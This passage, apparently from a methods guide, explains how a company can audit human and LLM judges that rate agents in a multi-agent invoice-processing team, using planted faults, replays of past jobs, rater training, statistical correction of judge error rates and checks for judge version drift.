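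Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was much more useful. The judge credited answers with 10.4 per cent of the claims they lacked, but missed only 0.1 per cent of the claims they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an engineer would know which lines to rewrite first.

The company should measure how often a judge approves bad work and how often it rejects good work, because overall accuracy can hide a judge that approves nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged AI feedback on students' faulty programs. Most approved over 96 per cent of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5 per cent of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right 91 per cent of the time, and one that approved every comment would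 be right 92.5 per cent of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but planting faults in the work a newer judge reviews would show whether it has the same weakness.

In some of the planted cases, no agent should be at fault. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) tested AI judges on simulated robot incidents, including genuine accidents, and the judges always blamed someone. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also planted faults in hardware and in people's actions, so an agent wasn't always at fault. For the invoice team, a broken currency table would be such a case.

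Another useful case is a reviewer that approves a correct program without testing it. Du and Chen's method records separately whether an agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty and whether the breach changed the outcome. A good rater would mark the reviewer down for skipping the tests without blaming it for a failure that never happened.

The company should decide what counts as a correct verdict on shared faults before it sees any verdicts. If two agents each make a mistake that would have ruined the program on its own, Du and Chen's method gives each agent a responsibility of ½. These are degrees of responsibility rather than shares, so they don't have to add up to 1.

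Planted cases can make a judge look better than it is. The edits may leave clues, which is why Xu and Gao compared judges with simple rules. The judge should also see only what it would see in normal use. When Guerra and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points on a five-point scale. An audit that shows the judge the answer would therefore overstate how well it works without it.

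### Replaying a random sample of jobs

The company could have caught the mistake about the reviewer by replaying past jobs without it. It would pick 20 jobs at random, restore each to the moment before the reviewer's first turn, and let the planner and coder finish alone. Its records show that the full team succeeds in 90 per cent of such jobs. The chance of 15 or fewer successes in the 20 replays is only 4 per cent if the reviewer adds nothing, but 95 per cent if the planner and coder's true success rate without the reviewer is 60 per cent.

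A typical result would be 12 successes. That would put the success rate without the reviewer between about 39 and 78 per cent, so the reviewer would add about 12 to 51 percentage points. This range is too wide to set the reviewer's exact share of the credit, but it is enough to decide whether to keep the reviewer, because at $1 per job the reviewer pays for itself if it prevents one $200 failure in every 200 jobs.

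The sample has to be random, because failed jobs show only the faults the reviewer missed. This replay also leaves out any faults the coder avoids because a review is coming. Those would show up only in a rerun from the start.

To audit the ratings more broadly, the company can rerun the same jobs with each agent removed in turn and compare the drop in performance with that agent's score. A large mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the rater is wrong, because other agents may have done the missing agent's work. The company could instead corrupt an agent's messages, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the resulting damage can reflect the agent's position in the workflow as well as the value of what it writes.

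Removal is also a poor way to judge a single message. Deleting an agent changes what later agents read, and *The Trace Is the State* shows mathematically that this can shift the estimated credit by an amount that more runs don't reduce. The shift is the same for every message the agent might have written at that step, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it differs between steps and can distort comparisons between agents. Comparing a message with others the agent could have written avoids this problem.

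The replay itself also needs checking, because hosted models can respond differently to identical input, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Shah's software therefore reports how often a replay repeats the recorded actions. The software doesn't cover tools with real side effects, so the invoice company should run its replays on a copy of its database. The company should first replay a few jobs with the reviewer still in place. If far fewer than 90 per cent of these replays succeed, something other than the reviewer's absence is lowering the results.

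### Training human raters

If the tests show that overseers undervalue the reviewer, training may help. In frame-of-reference training, raters learn a shared standard for good and bad work, practise on examples and compare their scores with experts' scores. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than four times as many studies as an earlier review and found that this training improves accuracy.

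It improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in differential accuracy, which measures how well a rater's scores on each quality follow the real differences between people. The company needs this to compare its agents on accuracy or cooperation.

Earlier studies may overstate how much training helps. According to *Rater training*, they lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easier to show an improvement. In its own experiment, which had a stricter control group, repeated practice ratings still improved accuracy. The invoice company's planted cases would make good practice material because they have known answers, but the company should keep some back to test whether the training worked.

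A scale that describes the behaviour each score requires builds part of the training into the rating form. On the reviewer's scale, a 5 might require a test of every currency the program handles, and a 1 might mean approval without any test. The company could also ask overseers to justify their scores to a colleague who has read the trace. This gives them a reason to read it themselves, although they may also lean towards what they expect the colleague to think. All the evidence on training here comes from people rating people, so the benefit of training for ratings of AI agents is still a prediction.

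### Correcting an AI judge's scores

Warning an AI judge about a bias often fails, as the anchoring experiments showed, but the company can correct the judge's scores afterwards. Suppose the judge approves or rejects each program. Let θ be the share of programs that are good, a the chance that the judge approves a good one, and r the chance that it rejects a bad one. The share it approves is then

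p = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − r),

which rearranges to

θ = (p + r − 1) / (a + r − 1).

The judge in this example approves 96 per cent of good programs (a) and rejects 25 per cent of bad ones (r). If it approves 90 per cent of the coder's programs, then the share of them that are good (θ) is (0.90 + 0.25 − 1)/(0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.15/0.21, or about 71 per cent. The company can estimate a and r from a sample of programs that people have checked.

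Jain and colleagues used this relationship in a regression that estimated the error rates of all 14 judges together. With human labels for the comments of five models, the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments was 1.2 percentage points. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points, and the best voting rule, which rejected a comment if any four judges objected, was off by up to 2.8 points. Without labels, the regression was off by 15.8 points. Producing the labels took about 200 hours.

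*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that combining human labels with ratings from a sufficiently accurate LLM judge can give more precise estimates than human labels alone.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects several biases at once in judges that choose between two answers. It adjusts the judge's confidence until it matches people's choices on average within many groups, such as pairs in which one answer is longer. The method can detect some unnamed biases from the text, but its mathematical guarantee is tighter for a bias that the user specifies, so if a swap test reveals length bias, the company should include each message's length in the correction. On five benchmarks, the method reduced bias and predicted people's choices better.

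### When correction fails

Correcting a judge's ratings can make a comparison between agents less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with a single shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero.

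The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. It was also weak overall, so the denominator a + r − 1 was small and magnified every error. In the coder's example above, where the denominator is 0.21, a one-point error in the approval rate moves the estimate by almost five points. In Fiedler's test, a method that used separate labels for each model correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but estimated its lead at about 15 points.

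The invoice company should therefore check its judge separately on the planner, coder and reviewer, because their work differs from one another's far more than two sets of quiz answers do. It should repeat the check for new kinds of task, because Fiedler's judges were much more reliable on mathematics than on biology. If the judge can barely tell good work from bad, improving it will help more than refining the formula.

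When a judge is replaced by a new version, the anchor essays described earlier can correct a change in average severity, but not a change in how the judge ranks the work. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. When the top 30 per cent were selected, switching to the new version changed 37 to 59 per cent of the selection. Some of this was noise, but the change was 12 to 35 percentage points larger than when the same version scored the proposals twice.

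Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so subtracting a constant couldn't have corrected its scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, even though its comments were specific to each one. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version with about 200 calls on examples of known quality. If only the average score has changed, the company can adjust for the difference. If the ranking has changed, it should score the old work again or keep the old judge. If the scores no longer separate good work from bad, it should reject the new version.

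A provider may also change a judge without announcing it. Li (*Who Drifted*, 2026) detects this by regularly rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The agents can't alter these examples, so a lasting shift in the examples' scores must come from the judge.

In Li's tests, the method used 200 labelled examples and rescored one for every five new items. It detected a change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 items. With 50 examples and less frequent rescoring, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. On the first dataset, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the runs in which nothing had changed. A company that knows when its judge changes can instead rescore all its labelled examples at once.

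No correction can remove a bias that the reference labels share. If the overseers who label the examples have read only the planner's report, they may also give the reviewer 5 points. Correcting the judge to match their labels would preserve the mistake, and the closer agreement would make the judge look more accurate. The overseers should read the full trace, and the company should test them on planted cases and compare some of their ratings with replays.

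### With little money

A team that can't afford all these checks could take them in this order:

1. Save complete traces, and hide titles and earlier scores from the rater. This costs almost nothing.
2. Before dropping an agent, replay 20 random jobs without it.
3. Plant ten errors and ten rescues, and add a few failures that no agent caused. Ten cases are enough to expose a bad rater. One that gets half of them wrong will make at least three mistakes in ten about 95 per cent of the time.
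4. Have someone label about 24 traces, from poor to excellent, and rescore them whenever the judge changes. Zhang and Yang found that roughly this many examples can be enough for a judge that still separates good work from bad, but a borderline result needs a larger check.
5. If titles have to stay visible, run the swap test with 196 pairs.

Rater training and regression correction take more time and more labelled work than these checks, so both can wait until the checks reveal an error worth fixing.
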